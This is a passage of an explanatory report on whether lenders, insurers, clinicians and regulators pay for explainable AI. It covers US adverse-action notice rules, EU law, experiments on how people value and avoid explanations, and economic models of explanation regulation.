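# Whether Buyers Pay for Explainable AI: Evidence from Credit, Insurance, Medicine and European Law

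## What counts as an explanation, and what counts as paying for one

An explanation is an account of why an AI model produced a particular output, or of how the model works in general. Explainable AI is the field concerned with giving people such explanations. They are needed because many models that predict well, especially neural networks, combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting them. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, whose hand-written rules became too complex for their users, and dates the revival of interest to 2016. By then researchers needed tools for inspecting large neural networks, industrial firms wanted to use AI in safety-critical machines, and the European Union had adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which made explanation a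 legal matter.

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers and found no agreement on what an explanation is. They proposed that explainability gives insights to a targeted audience to meet a need. This definition is loose, but it includes the audience, which matters because a firm that buys an explanation is often buying it for somebody else to read.

### One refused loan

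Suppose a US bank scores a car loan application with a model licensed from a software vendor, then refuses the loan. Four parties have some interest in why the application received that score.

The vendor's developers want explanations that help them repair the model. In *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), which covers a payment-fraud detection system, the developers' priorities are ease of debugging and fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. The vendor's sales staff want an explanation that satisfies the bank without revealing how the model works. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) note that vendors may be reluctant to explain proprietary models even to the independent testers whom some jurisdictions require.

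US law requires the lender to send a refused applicant an adverse action notice, which gives the principal reasons for the refusal or instructions for getting them. The lender therefore needs reasons that its lawyers can defend and its computers can produce in bulk. It also needs its own staff to understand the model well enough for model validation, which is testing by people independent of those who built it.

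An examiner, who inspects the bank for a government supervisor, wants an account of the whole model more than an account of one car loan. For national banks the supervisor is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance issued in April with two other agencies, covers how to validate a model's conceptual soundness, analyze its outcomes and check vendors' products. It also states that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. Later that year the OCC (2026) wrote a separate framework for its examiners. The framework deals mainly with generative AI and AI agents, and refers examiners to the April guidance for older kinds of model, including the car-loan scorer.

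An applicant who is refused credit wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and what would turn the refusal into an approval. According to Credit Plainly's consumer guide *Adverse Action Notice*, the applicant receives a letter that gives the reasons or explains how to request them. If a credit report influenced the decision, the letter also names the reporting company, and the applicant can request a free copy of the report from that company within 60 days. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must also show customers all the data that an AI system used to refuse them and offer a way to correct mistakes, as Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

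The applicant pays for none of this directly. The lender may recover some of the cost through interest and fees, but only from the borrowers it accepts. The payer (whoever bears the cost) and the recipient (whoever reads the explanation) are therefore different parties for the letter, but roughly the same for validation, where the bank pays and its own staff read the explanation.

The difference matters because a recipient who pays can cancel the contract when an explanation turns out to be useless, while one who doesn't pay can only complain or hope that somebody else will. The nonprofit Better Markets complained in November 2026 that the OCC's framework for bank examiners ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The gap is not very surprising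 in a framework written for examiners, but it means a bank can satisfy its examiner and still leave the applicant not knowing why they were rejected.

These roles are less fixed than the car loan example suggests. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews which found that people sometimes switch roles and look at a system as someone in a different job would. For example, a loan officer who has to phone the applicant will read the reasons first as the bank's employee and then much as the applicant would.

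### What vendors sell

At least five different things go by the name of explainability:

- Reason codes are short standard phrases naming a factor that lowered an applicant's score. The applicant's data and score go in, and a few phrases come out, such as high existing debt or a short credit history.
- Feature attributions, of which the method called SHAP is the best known, divide a model's output among its inputs. A finished model and one applicant's data go in, and out comes a number for each input, which the software calculates by varying the inputs and recording how the score moves.
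- Inherently interpretable models are simple enough to read directly, such as a scorecard, or an additive model that sums a separate contribution from each input. Past loans and their outcomes go in, as for any credit model, and what comes out is a model that doubles as its own explanation.
- Documentation includes the model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose, training data, tests and limits. The developers' records and test results go in, and a document about the model in general comes out, with nothing in it about the car loan.
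- Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The network's parameters and its internal activity on chosen inputs go in, and out comes a claim about which internal parts do what.

Reason codes and attributions usually explain a single decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this local explanation and think it matters mainly to customers. Explanations of a whole model matter more to developers, validators and regulators. The Pérez-Cruz paper discusses interpretable models and attributions at some length but mentions mechanistic methods only in a footnote, which suggests that research on those methods had little connection to bank supervision in 2025.

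A buyer who tries to compare these products on fidelity soon meets a difficulty. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, took three published tests and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The test called infidelity asks whether the attributions predict how the score moves when somebody disturbs the inputs. The other two work by deletion. Write *s* for the strength of the model's support for refusal:

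- sufficiency = *s*(full application) − *s*(only the inputs that the explanation names), where lower is better;
- comprehensiveness = *s*(full application) − *s*(everything except those inputs), where higher is better.

A model might refuse anyone with either heavy debts or a recent default, and an applicant might have both. An explanation that names only the debts passes the sufficiency test with a score of zero, because the debts alone still lead to a refusal. It also scores zero on comprehensiveness, but there zero is a failure, because the default would lead to a refusal even without the debts. Both tests measure something real, so a vendor's claim that its explanations are faithful means little until the vendor says which test it used and why that test suits the reader.

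### How a buyer pays

Willingness to pay is the most a person or firm would give up, in money or anything else, to get something.

The most obvious way buyers can pay for explanations is by paying more for the same software with them than without them. This is hard to observe because contracts for business software seldom price the explanation separately. Experiments can provide the comparison. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants were willing to pay an average of 1.774 game coins for AI advice with some explanation and 1.005 for AI advice with none.

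Such figures are more reliable when people have to honor their bids. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of AI assistants, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants, and the researchers then picked one assistant at random. Those who had bid at least the cost of providing it bought access at that cost, and the rest got nothing. Because a bid determined whether participants bought access but not the price, they did best to bid what the assistant was worth to them, since any other bid risked overpaying or missing a purchase they wanted. Few banks, however, buy software through this kind of bidding.

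A lender can also pay for an explanation by using a model it can read instead of one that predicts better, and bearing the losses from extra defaults. It gives up nothing if the readable model predicts just as well. Evidence of such a payment would be a record showing that the lender tested both models on the same loans, chose the less accurate one, and had more defaults as a result. Beaudouin and colleagues cite a 2018 industry report that listed explainability as one reason banks had not adopted better-performing AI to detect money laundering. This evidence is limited because old data systems or caution would lead to the same choice.

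Staff and validation time is better documented, through payroll, hours logged for each validation, and the number of weeks between a finished model and its approval. Validators also test data and performance, so the useful comparison is between opaque and readable models inside the same bank. One would expect the opaque ones to take longer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a lack of explainability tends to push a model used in a high-risk area into a higher risk class, which brings more frequent and more intensive checks. Explanations also take computing time. The fraud system in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* handles about 4.2 million transactions a day and has 200 milliseconds to prepare the data for each one, score it and explain the score.

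Finally, a buyer can turn down a product that nobody can explain to it. Purchasing files would show this if they recorded why each bid lost. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates in effect requires firms to turn down such products. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under its standards, a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. In Britain, by contrast, half the respondents to a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the same paper cites, had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models. Perhaps these firms had no better-explained alternative, and they might have given up something else for full understanding, but they were not willing to do without the product.

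Some costs never appear in the buyer's accounts in any of these forms. Beaudouin and colleagues list seven costs, including exposed trade secrets, slower product launches and help to criminals who learn how a detection system works. Another is less freedom in later decisions, because a lender that gives a reason once implicitly commits itself to applying it again.

### Why forecasts and surveys show little

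Market research firms' estimates of the size of the explainable AI market differ too widely to settle whether anyone pays for it. For 2025, SkyQuest's *Explainable AI Market Size, Share, and Growth Analysis* gives $932 million, Fortune Business Insights' *Explainable AI Market Size, Share, and Industry Analysis* gives $9.39 billion, and Knowledge Sourcing's *Explainable AI Market* gives $11.476 billion, about twelve times SkyQuest's figure. Roots Analysis's *Explainable AI Market* gives $8.01 million for 2024, which may well be a slip for billions.

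The firms are presumably counting different things, since counting errors are unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap. Fortune Business Insights divides its market into applications such as drug discovery, fraud detection, predictive maintenance and supply chain management, and people buy software for all of these whether or not it provides explanations. Knowledge Sourcing's list of market developments includes a Fujitsu image-recognition technology whose stated benefit is a 2% gain in accuracy. A bank that buys a fraud detector with an explanation screen pays a single price for both, so a forecaster can count all of that price as spending on explainable AI or almost none of it.

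Surveys of stated preference have a different weakness, in that respondents do not have to pay for what they say they prefer. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), respondents chose between pairs of explanations, some of them for refused loans. The explanations differed in type, complexity and how specific their terms were, but not in price. The study can therefore show which explanations respondents preferred, but not whether they would pay for them.

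Firms' answers also need careful reading, because a bank that calls explainability a priority may be accurately reporting what its regulator asks about. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) observes that financial institutions rank explainability as a high priority in surveys, but that legislation is one of the main reasons they adopt internal rules about it. Without legislation, he notes, their motivation drops sharply. He also cites a survey on AI for legal work, where there is less legal pressure of this kind, in which effectiveness mattered more than explanation.

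### Tests of understanding

In this report, a reader understands a model if, after reading an explanation, they can predict what the model will do, spot its errors, or contest or change its decision. These abilities are easier to check than whether the reader liked the explanation.

Prediction is the simplest of these to measure. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 online participants went through three training sessions of five examples each and took a short test after each session on predicting the classifier's decisions. Uninformative explanations made their predictions worse.

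An experimenter can test whether an explanation helps people detect errors by planting a fault and counting the readers who find it. In a well-known example, an image classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, and a map of the parts of the picture that influenced the classifier reveals the fault. In lending, the mistake may be in the applicant's file rather than in the model. If a notice gives high debts as the reason for a refusal, an applicant with no debts can see that something is wrong.

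Evidence that people can contest or change a decision would include appeals filed, refusals reversed and later applications approved. Górski rightly treats contesting and changing as separate aims. An applicant who learns that the model counted her age against her has an argument for a court, but she cannot change her age. If she learns instead that cancelling some credit cards would reverse the result, she has a way to get the loan but perhaps no grounds for a challenge. The EU's Court of Justice has tied explanation to contesting. In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman whom a mobile operator turned away after an automated credit check, it held that the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge the automated decision", as quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026).

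A compliance artifact is a document or output that satisfies a rule but fails all three tests. Górski calls something close to this "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance without substantive effect. Even a curt notice that says only that debts are too high is not a compliance artifact if the debts were the real reason, because the applicant can pay them down. A clearer example would be a lender using AI that ticks a stock reason on the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sample form when that reason does not accurately or specifically identify the real one, which could lead the applicant to fix the wrong problem. The bureau said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) that lenders may not do this.

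An artifact can still be worth paying for. The compliance officers and regulators in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* want tamper-evident logs from which they can reconstruct a decision, though most such records will probably go unread. But if the applicant for the car loan sues for discrimination two years after the decision, and the vendor has since replaced the model, the bank's file may be the only evidence of what the old model computed.

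## What an explanation is worth to the party that pays

For the bank that refused the car loan, buying explanations is an investment like any other. Its yearly gain is

gain = *D* + *P* + *S* − *A* − *C* − *H*

Here *D* is the profit from better decisions, for instance when someone spots a faulty input before it leads to bad loans. *P* is the penalties the bank expects to avoid, and *S* is the profit on sales it wins because customers prefer a lender that gives reasons. *A* is the profit it loses if it must use a less accurate model, *C* is the cost of software and staff time, and *H* is the harm from revealing damaging facts, such as evidence that the model lowers women's scores.

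*P* is an average over events that may never happen. Massachusetts settled with a student loan company for $2.5 million over bias in its AI lending, as ABA Banking Journal reported in *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). A bank that thinks an explanation would cut its yearly chance of such a settlement by ten percentage points should value that reduction at $250,000 a year, not counting lawyers' fees.

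Now take an invented bank for which *S*, *A* and *H* are all zero, and count in thousands of dollars a year. Explanations that give its staff full understanding of the model cost 300, improve decisions by 100 and avoid 250 in penalties. A compliance artifact costs 40, improves nothing and avoids 200. The bank's choice depends on what its examiners do:

| Situation | Gain from full understanding | Gain from the artifact | What the bank buys |
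|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners accept either | 100 + 250 − 300 = 50 | 200 − 40 = 160 | The artifact |
| Examiners test fidelity, so the artifact avoids nothing | 100 + 250 − 300 = 50 | 0 − 40 = −40 | Full understanding |
| No penalty exists | 100 − 300 = −200 | 0 − 40 = −40 | Neither |

The examiners' test can work even if it is fairly unreliable. If they catch the artifact with probability *q*, it avoids 200(1 − *q*) in penalties, and full understanding becomes the better purchase once *q* passes 55%. Larger fines alone have much less effect, because they raise the artifact's value nearly as much as the value of understanding. If every penalty grows by a factor *k*, the net gain is 250*k* − 200 from full understanding and 200*k* − 40 from the artifact, so the artifact remains the better purchase until penalties are 3.2 times as large.

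Small changes to the other terms can also reverse the result. If the full explanation revealed a fact that would cost the bank 60 to disclose or correct, the bank's gain from buying it would fall from 50 to −10, and a bank facing a fidelity test would buy neither product. The 100 assigned to better decisions may also be too high, since explanations do not always help the people who read them.

This calculation leaves out the benefit to refused applicants. Giving them reasons could save them a million dollars in futile applications, but that would add nothing to the bank's gain unless they would otherwise sue or go elsewhere. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) suggest treating explanations of credit scores as a public good, roughly one that private buyers undersupply because most of the benefit goes to other people. They propose an intermediary to help provide the explanations.

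### How an artifact keeps its value

The result in the table depends entirely on whether the artifact really avoids the 200. It is not obvious why an examiner or a judge would credit a firm for a document that explains nothing.

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American civil rights statutes barred employers from discriminating but left it unclear what counted as compliance. Employers responded with visible measures such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed respect for the law but left managers mostly free to manage as before. Personnel specialists and lawyers then recommended these measures to other employers as good practice, and in time judges began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity,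 because the regulated organizations end up supplying part of the law's content. She and her colleagues later examined federal discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to such structures.

Edelman's account differs from the invented bank in two ways. The bank knows that its artifact is hollow and buys it because it is cheap, whereas Edelman's account doesn't require anyone to be cynical. A compliance officer may believe that explaining means keeping a chart of feature attributions in every loan file, since other banks do so and the vendor recommends it. The second difference is that the 200 would grow as more banks bought the same product and examiners got used to seeing it.

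The Massachusetts settlement shows that symbolic changes can be hard to separate from substantive ones. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office objected that the lender, Earnest, had practices that kept applicants from understanding their creditworthiness and lacked fair-lending policies. Earnest agreed to set up a detailed governance structure and maintain written policies on AI, the kind of measures Edelman wrote about. But it also agreed to stop using a variable called the "Cohort Default Rate" and a "Knockout Rule" based on immigration status, changes that directly affect who gets a loan.

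Edelman's critics mostly accept that symbolic compliance happens and dispute how often it stays symbolic. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 American workplaces over three decades. Diversity training did little to raise the share of women and Black employees in management, but broad increases followed when employers made particular staff or committees responsible for the results. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), argued that vague privacy law combined with active regulators had strengthened privacy officers inside firms and produced deeper changes than detailed rules had elsewhere.

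A more basic complaint is that the theory can fit almost any outcome, because a policy that changes nothing looks symbolic and one that works can be explained as a symbolic policy that later had real effects. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) offer a claim that is easier to test. They studied American firms that had promised to police their own environmental compliance, and found that firms were more likely to keep the promise when regulators inspected them heavily. The bank in the invented case behaves the same way, buying understanding only after examiners start checking.

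### Choosing not to see the explanation

The harm of bad facts, *H*, is easy to leave out of a budget, but it can change what people do with explanations that are already available. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested this with real loans in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026). Chan had 2,512 online participants (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*) act as loan officers for a private US lender. They reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed borrowers, with details that included income, race, gender and family size. In each pair, an AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. A participant could follow the AI and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both. Chan told participants that the lender would act on their answers alone if a random draw picked their response.

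Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received $1 only if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. Many could then choose whether to see the AI's risk scores, an explanation of them, or both.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the scores and about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more interested than the others in the scores, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The difference was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness. It almost disappeared when Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even (as specified in the registered plan, *Preference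 for Explainable AI Experiment*, 2025). So these participants were not avoiding information in general.

When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, participants became 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem gives this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. Overriding the AI meant funding a borrower it had predicted would default, so participants on a repayment bonus could protect the bonus and avoid guilt by not looking at the explanation.

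This motive explains only part of the gap between 80% and 45%. The bonus accounts for around nine percentage points, and many participants with no stake in repayment also skipped the explanation, perhaps because they were not curious. The sums were also tiny, and nobody risked a job or a lawsuit. A real loan officer would have more money at stake, but her compliance department might also ask why she never opened the explanation.

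Chan's participants were willing to punish this sort of ignorance. In another part of the study, they could pay a little to cut the bonus of someone who had made a selfish decision. They took 13.3% of earnings from people on repayment bonuses who had accepted a biased recommendation, and the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias. Recording who opened which explanation might therefore change behavior more than improving the explanations would. Without such a record, a bank that rewards its staff only for repayment may be giving them a reason not to read the explanations it pays for.

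### Undervaluing a useful explanation

Chan's second experiment left out fairness and tested whether people can tell when an explanation would help them. Its registered plan, *Value of AI Explanations* (2025), called for 1,000 participants. Each would guess whether a past applicant, whom an AI had labeled high risk, had repaid a loan. They would be able to bid for a one-line explanation naming the main feature behind the label. The bidding worked much like that in the PRISM-X study of AI assistants, so it made sense to bid what the explanation was worth. Some bidders would see the explanation only after their guess was final, when it could satisfy their curiosity but not improve the guess.

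Participants bid for the explanation, then received a free private note and bid again. The note said that the applicant's two-year employment gap came from an accredited training program. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant a job loss. The note therefore gave participants grounds to distrust the AI's label only if the gap was the main reason for it, which they could learn only from the explanation. Although this made the explanation more useful, bids fell by 25.6%.

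In a hypothetical example that illustrates the size of the mistake, a correct guess pays $1 and the employment gap is the main reason for half of all high-risk labels.

- Before the note, 60% of applicants default whichever feature is behind the label. The best guess is always "default". It is right 60% of the time with or without the explanation, which is therefore worth nothing to someone who cares only about the money.
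- After the note, only 20% default where the gap is behind the label, while 60% still default where something else is. Over both halves 40% default, so without the explanation the best guess is now "repaid", again right 60% of the time.
- With the note and the explanation, a participant guesses "repaid" when the gap is behind the label and is right 80% of the time. Otherwise she guesses "default" and is right 60% of the time. Her average is 70%.

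The explanation's value has risen from nothing to 10 cents, so a participant who lowers her bid is making a mistake. Chan attributes the mistake to a failure of contingent reasoning, in which people don't work out what they would do under each possible answer. They may also feel that the note has already told them what they needed to know.

When Chan first walked participants through the two cases, bids rose by 23.7% after the note. The walk-through may have worked partly by hinting that the explanation was worth more, but it did point people toward the right answer. The task was also narrow, with one applicant and one relevant fact. But if the error carries over to lending, a bank that asks its loan officers what explanations are worth to them will get too low a figure, and the officers who know most about their applicants may give the lowest figures.

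### Explanations and competition

How much an explanation adds to sales depends on what competitors offer. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) uses a model of two competing firms to show that a law requiring full explanations can fail to make customers better off, even if they like explanations and software can produce them for almost nothing.

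The firms sell a product that relies on AI, such as a loan. A customer's benefit from buying is

*u* = *V* + *θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)|*x* − *e*|

*V* is the product's base value to the customer, *q* is its quality, *θ* is how much she cares about quality, and *p* is the price. The last term is how much a poor explanation lowers the product's value to her. The explanation level *ξ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the decision the firm explains, for example six of the eight factors behind a score. The customer's position *x* is the kind of explanation that would suit her, *e* is the kind the firm provides, and *t* is how much a mismatch bothers her. Firms with different explanation methods sit at opposite ends of a line, and firms with the same method sit together in the middle. Each firm also spends *βq*² on quality.

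A regulator sets *ξ*, either as a requirement or as a standard that firms may decline to offer. After that, the firms choose their quality and then their prices, and every customer buys from one of them.

Mismatch is bad for customers but useful to firms, because a customer who likes one firm's explanations will accept a higher price before she leaves. Fuller explanations reduce the mismatch and make the firms easier to substitute for each other. In the model, if the firms use different methods and offer equal quality, the price is *t*(1 − *ξ*), where *ξ* is the share of the decision explained. With *t* at $100, each firm charges $100 when it explains nothing, $20 when it explains 80% of the decision, and $0 when it explains everything. At a price of zero, neither firm can recover what it spent on quality, so both leave the market and the customers the law was meant to help have nothing to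 buy.

The result depends on *βt*, which is high when quality is expensive to improve and customers care a lot about getting the right kind of explanation. When *βt* is below 4/9, the regulator can require full explanations without doing damage. When it is small enough, a requirement adds nothing, because both firms would meet the regulator's standard anyway. Above 4/9, the best requirement is less than full explanation. If the firms use the same method, however, the model has no equilibrium above 4/9, which is more a gap in the model's predictions than a forecast of harm.

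In this version, requiring some explanation generally raises total welfare (firms' profits plus customers' benefits), which is also hard to guess from the title. In a later version, which *Marketing Science* published in 2025 as *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the regulator maximizes consumer surplus alone, and flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation. In *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Davis adds that customers may prefer less than full explanation because it can encourage firms to offer better products.

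The model assumes that explaining costs the firms nothing, does not make the AI less accurate and gives away no trade secrets, and that every customer wants more explanation. Under these assumptions, unregulated firms in the 2022 version explain a great deal. Where they use different methods and customers divide mainly over explanations, they choose *ξ* = 1 − 1/(36*βt*), so at *βt* = 1 they would voluntarily explain about 97% of each decision. It is hard to think of a lender that does this, which suggests that the drawbacks missing from the model matter a good deal in practice.

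The model also assumes that every customer ends up buying. A refused credit applicant buys nothing, and she sees the lender's reasons only after choosing where to apply, so a clearer refusal letter can hardly have attracted her. The model suits insurance, which Davis says the researchers focused on, better than refused credit, because insurance shoppers can compare what each firm tells them before they commit.

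### Earning money from explanations

There is some evidence that explanations can bring in revenue, since participants in the financial advice experiment described earlier offered more for explained advice. But an explanation that pleases a customer may not help her understand. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) used a field experiment at a technology firm and several online experiments to compare explanations of how an algorithm works with explanations of why the firm uses it. Participants considered explanations of purpose fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. A lender could therefore keep customers quite satisfied with a sentence about responsible lending, even though it would leave them unable to predict, correct or contest a decision.

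Customers also don't clearly favor the explanations that would be most useful to them. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, which a refused applicant needs to know if she plans to apply again. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, respondents considering refused loans showed no significant preference among three formats, including counterfactuals. For approved loans, they preferred a ranking of the most important factors to a counterfactual.

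Advertising is another possible source of revenue. In *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023) proposed that firms auction the space next to an explanation. An applicant who learns that a job required Python would see an advertisement for a Python course. Greene and colleagues also considered charging applicants for explanations, as credit bureaus charge for extra reports, but doubted that this would bring in much.

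Their own estimate for advertising is also small. They assumed that refused credit card applicants would click on 2.56% of advertisements, the same rate as people using a search engine, at $3.44 a click, and that accepted applicants would click on 0.52%, at $0.86 a click. With 15.1 million refusals and 60.4 million acceptances a year in the United States, the whole industry would earn about $1.6 million. Each refusal would bring in just under 9 cents, too little to pay for much staff time.

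Greene and colleagues also simulated how a lender might increase this income, using a German credit dataset and assuming that advertisers would pay ten times as much for some features as for others. Scaled up to the US market, the simulated lender earned $4.5 million with honest explanations. Steering explanations toward the expensive features raised this to $9.4 million, and padding them with an expensive feature that the applicant did not need to change raised it to $11.2 million. The lender earned $14.7 million by refusing more people, and $45.1 million by combining refusals with padding.

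The authors acknowledge that their simulation leaves out the profit a lender loses when it turns away good borrowers. On their figures, even an expensive advertisement brings in only about 88 cents per refusal, so few lenders would reject a sound customer for it. Steering is the more plausible danger because it costs the lender almost nothing. Often several changes would each reverse the same decision, and an applicant cannot tell that the lender chose the one with the highest-paying advertiser.

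### What patients and clinicians would give up for explanations

Medicine has the largest set of studies in which people weigh explanations against other things. These studies use discrete choice experiments, in which respondents choose repeatedly between hypothetical products that differ in attributes such as accuracy, price and waiting time. Researchers infer from the choices how much of one attribute people would give up for another. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 such studies of patients, clinicians and the public, published between 2021 and 2026.

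Effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 settings compared. Eleven of the studies included explainability, and it came first in one of them, a 2025 study of 300 members of the South African public. That study did not include effectiveness, so respondents never had to choose between explanations and greater accuracy. Explainability came last in a 2026 study of 396 Chinese patients, which did include effectiveness.

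Only eight studies estimated prices for attributes, and Zhang and colleagues list just the highest and lowest price from each. Two of the eight, both with members of the Chinese public, included explainability. It was neither the most nor the least valuable attribute in either study, so any price respondents put on it should lie between the two extremes. In one study, prices ranged from 0.84 yuan to 11.45 yuan (about $0.12 to $1.62), with the highest for practical usefulness of the information. In the other, they ranged from 0.83 yuan to 24.01 yuan (about $3.39), with the highest for results entirely specific to the patient's symptoms instead of 60% specific. These respondents would therefore have paid at most a few dollars for an explanation.

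People may be willing to pay much more for human oversight. In an Australian study of radiation therapy, 533 members of the public would have paid $79 for AI that assisted clinicians rather than acted autonomously. People who cannot judge an explanation may prefer to pay for somebody who can, although the study did not offer explainability as an alternative.

Clinicians do not seem to value explanations much more highly. US primary care providers, US radiologists and Australian radiation oncology staff all put effectiveness first in the three studies that asked clinicians about explainability. The Australian study measured value in time instead of money, and staff would have accepted a wait of 111 minutes to keep accuracy from falling below its current level. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* reports interviews with clinicians about software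 that reads electrocardiograms. Most had no particular wish to know how an algorithm reached its answer as long as its accuracy was high. One said, "I actually want to know less", because clinicians already had too much to deal with. A few did want explanations, partly to learn where an algorithm was weak.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and the results depend on the options researchers offered. Zhang and colleagues point to a study in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while waiting time ranged only from nothing to half an hour, which would tend to make accuracy look more important. The experiments also give explanations little chance to be useful, because they present each product's accuracy to respondents as a fact. A hospital has to find out whether the vendor's figure holds for its own patients, and an explanation could help with that.

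## How a lender turns a credit score into reasons for refusal

The patients and clinicians in these experiments could choose a product without explanations, but a US lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its reasons in an adverse action notice. The lender calculates most of these reasons, and the calculation involves more choices than the applicant would suspect from the letter.

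### What the notice must contain

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating against women. In 1976 it extended the Act to race, age and other characteristics, and added the duty to give reasons. The Senate committee behind the amendments argued that lenders would discriminate less if they knew they had to explain their decisions. It also expected refused applicants to learn where their credit fell short and get a chance to correct decisions based on wrong information. The Federal Reserve Board (1999), which wrote the detailed rules at the time, thought that notices let some recipients identify and remedy credit problems, and might also help to detect discrimination.

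Those detailed rules are Regulation B, now the responsibility of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and any reasons it gives for a refusal must be specific. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the part of the rule that stops a lender from simply citing its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score. The bank that refused the car loan therefore has to name what pulled the score down, and can't just write that the applicant scored 90 and needed 120.

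The CFPB's official commentary on this part of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal factor, even if its connection with creditworthiness would be unclear to the applicant, as with the age of a car. The commentary sets no number of reasons but advises that "more than four reasons is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". A lender also "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

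That permission can leave the applicant unsure what to change. If the reason given is her length of residence, she can guess that it was too short, but if it is "number of credit accounts", she can't tell whether to open an account or close one.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate list when the lender has used a credit score. According to the Federal Reserve Board (2011), the lender must disclose the score, its date and source, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, and under the commentary they cannot replace the lender's own reasons. The letter about the car loan may therefore contain two lists, which may well differ if the bank's own model also considered her income or the size of the loan.

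The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, describes changes to the rules on discriminatory effects, on discouraging people from applying, and on special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes alters the notice, and the commentary that the CFPB displayed a month after they took effect still contained the wording quoted above.

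The amendments weaken one of the notice's original purposes. If a notice reveals that a lender relies on a factor that hurts one group more than another, the regulation no longer treats that effect as grounds for a claim. It still forbids using the factor as a stand-in for race or sex. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organizations sued over the changes in October. A separate rule in May dropped denial reasons from the data that small-business lenders must report to the government (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Officials could have used that data to compare reasons across lenders.

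### Two lawful methods, two different reasons

A scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary allows a lender to find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for a group of applicants. The lender then names the factors on which she falls furthest below that average. The group can be everyone who applied, or only those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark.

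Suppose the bank's scorecard for car loans has four factors and a pass mark of 120, and more points always mean lower risk. Card utilization is the share of the applicant's credit card limits that she has used, delinquencies are late payments, and inquiries are lenders' recent checks of her credit report.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
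|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 20 | 45 | 25 | 28 | 8 |
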